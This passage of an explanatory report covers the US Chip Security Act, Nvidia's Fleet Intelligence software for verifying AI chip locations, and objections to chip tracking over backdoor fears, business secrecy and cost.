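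On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, 2026). Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law, but it had not as of early December.

The act may require less than its supporters hope. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the mechanism. The options include timed location checks and "periodic on-site audits or inventories." Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner could prepare for inspections held at regular intervals. The wording would also allow surprise visits, so the act's effect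 will depend heavily on what the department decides.

The chip industry has questioned whether location checks can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

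Nvidia's products support Foster's account. According to Wccftech, the company confirmed in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reports that the software would estimate a chip's location partly from how long it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers, much as IAPS had proposed. The service, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026.

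On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and they would use the software to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. That is fewer than Megaspeed alone bought, and about 2% of the AI chips that McGuire estimates Nvidia made in 2025.

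TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no starting date and has not explained how it will verify locations during an audit. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has also not announced a penalty for customers who refuse. Nvidia's technical introduction to the service describes health monitoring and integrity checks but no timing test, so it is unclear whether the current version includes one. The software can prove cryptographically that a chip is genuine only for Blackwells and the newer Vera Rubin generation. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100s and H200s in most of the American smuggling cases, it can only report data.

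### Objections to tracking

The Chinese government has treated tracking as a security threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained "backdoors", hidden features that would let outsiders access or control it. The Decoder reports that Nvidia strongly denies this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes the company as saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

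The known software does not match the accusation well. Customers install it themselves, anyone can inspect the source code of the part that runs on their machines, and Nvidia says that part can only read data. But Beijing has reason to worry about the wider danger. IAPS discusses "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip that could not prove its location. A foreign hospital or army would have good reason to fear such a switch, though a location check does not need one. Baker and colleagues suggest that where a system can also enforce rules, several parties should have to approve any action, so that no single government could turn off another's computers.

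Tracking could also expose business secrets. A chip's location to within a few hundred kilometres reveals little, but Fleet Intelligence also collects data on how heavily customers use their chips, which a competitor or spy might want. IAPS would limit the system to claims the owner chooses to make, such as that a chip is not in China. Owners would not be entirely free to stay silent, though, because an authority could treat silence as a reason to investigate. Checking what chips compute would be much more intrusive, so Baker and colleagues emphasise analysing the data without revealing it to inspectors.

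IAPS's cost estimate of $1 million is less than the price of 50 H100s, but it leaves out paying people to investigate failed checks. If 1% of 4.5 million new chips failed for innocent reasons, they would have 45,000 failures to explain. Regulators could reduce the work by checking chips in groups, since one bad connection will usually affect a whole site. Nvidia and its customers would bear other costs, including lost sales to buyers who did not want American software on their machines.

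IAPS argues that tracking could be worth the expense if it let Washington relax export bans and licence requirements that cover whole countries. The November rule does not relax them in return for tracking. A Malaysian-owned data centre needs a licence for new Nvidia chips even if it can prove where its existing ones are, though that proof might make BIS more likely to approve its application.
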